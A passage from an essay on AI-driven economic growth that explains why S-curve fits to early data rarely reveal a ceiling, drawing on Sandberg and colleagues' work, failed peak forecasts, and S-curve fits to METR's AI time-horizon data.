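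*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argues partly along these lines. It predicts that AI will spread through the economy as a series of S-curves, which together would make growth faster for a while, possibly much faster, before it settles down again. The essay finds it hard to imagine annual growth ever reaching 30% "on a sustained basis". This is compatible with a short explosion. On Path D with a ceiling of 1,000, for example, growth does not stay above 30% for long.

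The essay's reason for expecting growth to slow resembles the earlier argument about product lines. A pizzeria can keep making pizza more efficiently, but customers eventually have enough and turn to hamburgers, where many of the pizzeria's ideas are useless. This explains why each product has its own S-curve. How quickly new S-curves can start is a separate question, and AI researchers might speed up that part of the process.

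### Why early data rarely reveal the ceiling

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why attempts to estimate the ceiling from the curve itself usually fail. The paper models a general S-curve as dy/dt = k·H(y)·y, where the damping term H is close to 1 when y is small and falls to zero at the ceiling. Early data contain a lot of information about k and almost none about H.

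In their clearest example, H is exactly 1 until the quantity is halfway to its ceiling. Up to that point the curve is a pure exponential, so even infinitely many perfect measurements taken before then would not reveal the ceiling. A logistic curve's growth rate falls from the start, so in principle three perfect measurements are enough to determine the whole curve. With noisy data that advantage mostly disappears, and a forecaster who assumes a logistic curve without good reason gets a precise answer that comes from the assumption.

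The paper also tests the method on simulated data with a known ceiling. It estimates the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points, all from before the curve's halfway point. The true ceiling is 1, and over 500 repetitions the estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 if k was already known. Even this test makes the method look better than it is, because it assumes beforehand that the ceiling is between 0 and 2, and the middle of that range is the right answer.

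Path D has the same problem. In year 30, output is 9.8 with a ceiling of 1,000 and 10 with no ceiling, a gap much smaller than the errors in most historical estimates. Measuring the strength of the feedback doesn't help either. With a ceiling, the feedback exponent is (K − 2Y)/(K − Y), which is 0.99 when output is 10 and the ceiling is 1,000. Without a ceiling it is 1. That difference of 0.01 is much smaller than the standard error of 0.05 in Roodman's estimate of the exponent, which used 12,000 years of data.

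Fitted S-curves also usually underestimate the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues find that forecasters tend to place the halfway point close to the present and the ceiling at around twice the current level. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have kept forecasting an imminent peak since then, but production has kept rising. A paper from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would infect 14 million people in total, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many cases. Sandberg and colleagues therefore suggest treating an early estimate of a ceiling as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that the damping sets in quickly.

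Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons. The curve reached half its ceiling on 6 June 2025, five months before the newest model in their data was released, which would put the ceiling at twice the mid-2025 horizon. The S-curve fitted the data much more closely than METR's exponential, but they note that the two fits are not directly comparable. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, while Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted the horizons themselves, which gives the latest models most of the weight.

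They meant to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to predict a plateau. The date now looks too early as a prediction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which criticizes METR's methods, reproduced the plot from METR's public data in October 2026, and the plot still showed an exponential increase.

Their second, more useful model treats capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for the ability to reason step by step, which developers began to train explicitly in 2024. Ge and colleagues prove that when several S-curves multiply, the product grows exponentially at first, then slows each time a component flattens, and levels off only after the last one does. An exponential trend can therefore consist entirely of S-curves. Whether it continues depends on new ones arriving, and the existing data contain no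 information about whether they will.

The best remedy, according to Sandberg and colleagues, is to know the mechanism or to have an independent estimate of the ceiling. For the world economy, the physical limits give only upper bounds. A practical limit, such as a few tasks that machines never learn, could be a hundred times lower. Whether the ceiling is 20 or 1,000 determines whether Path D ever grows at 30%, but output in year 20 is 2.3 with the lower ceiling and 2.5 with the higher one.
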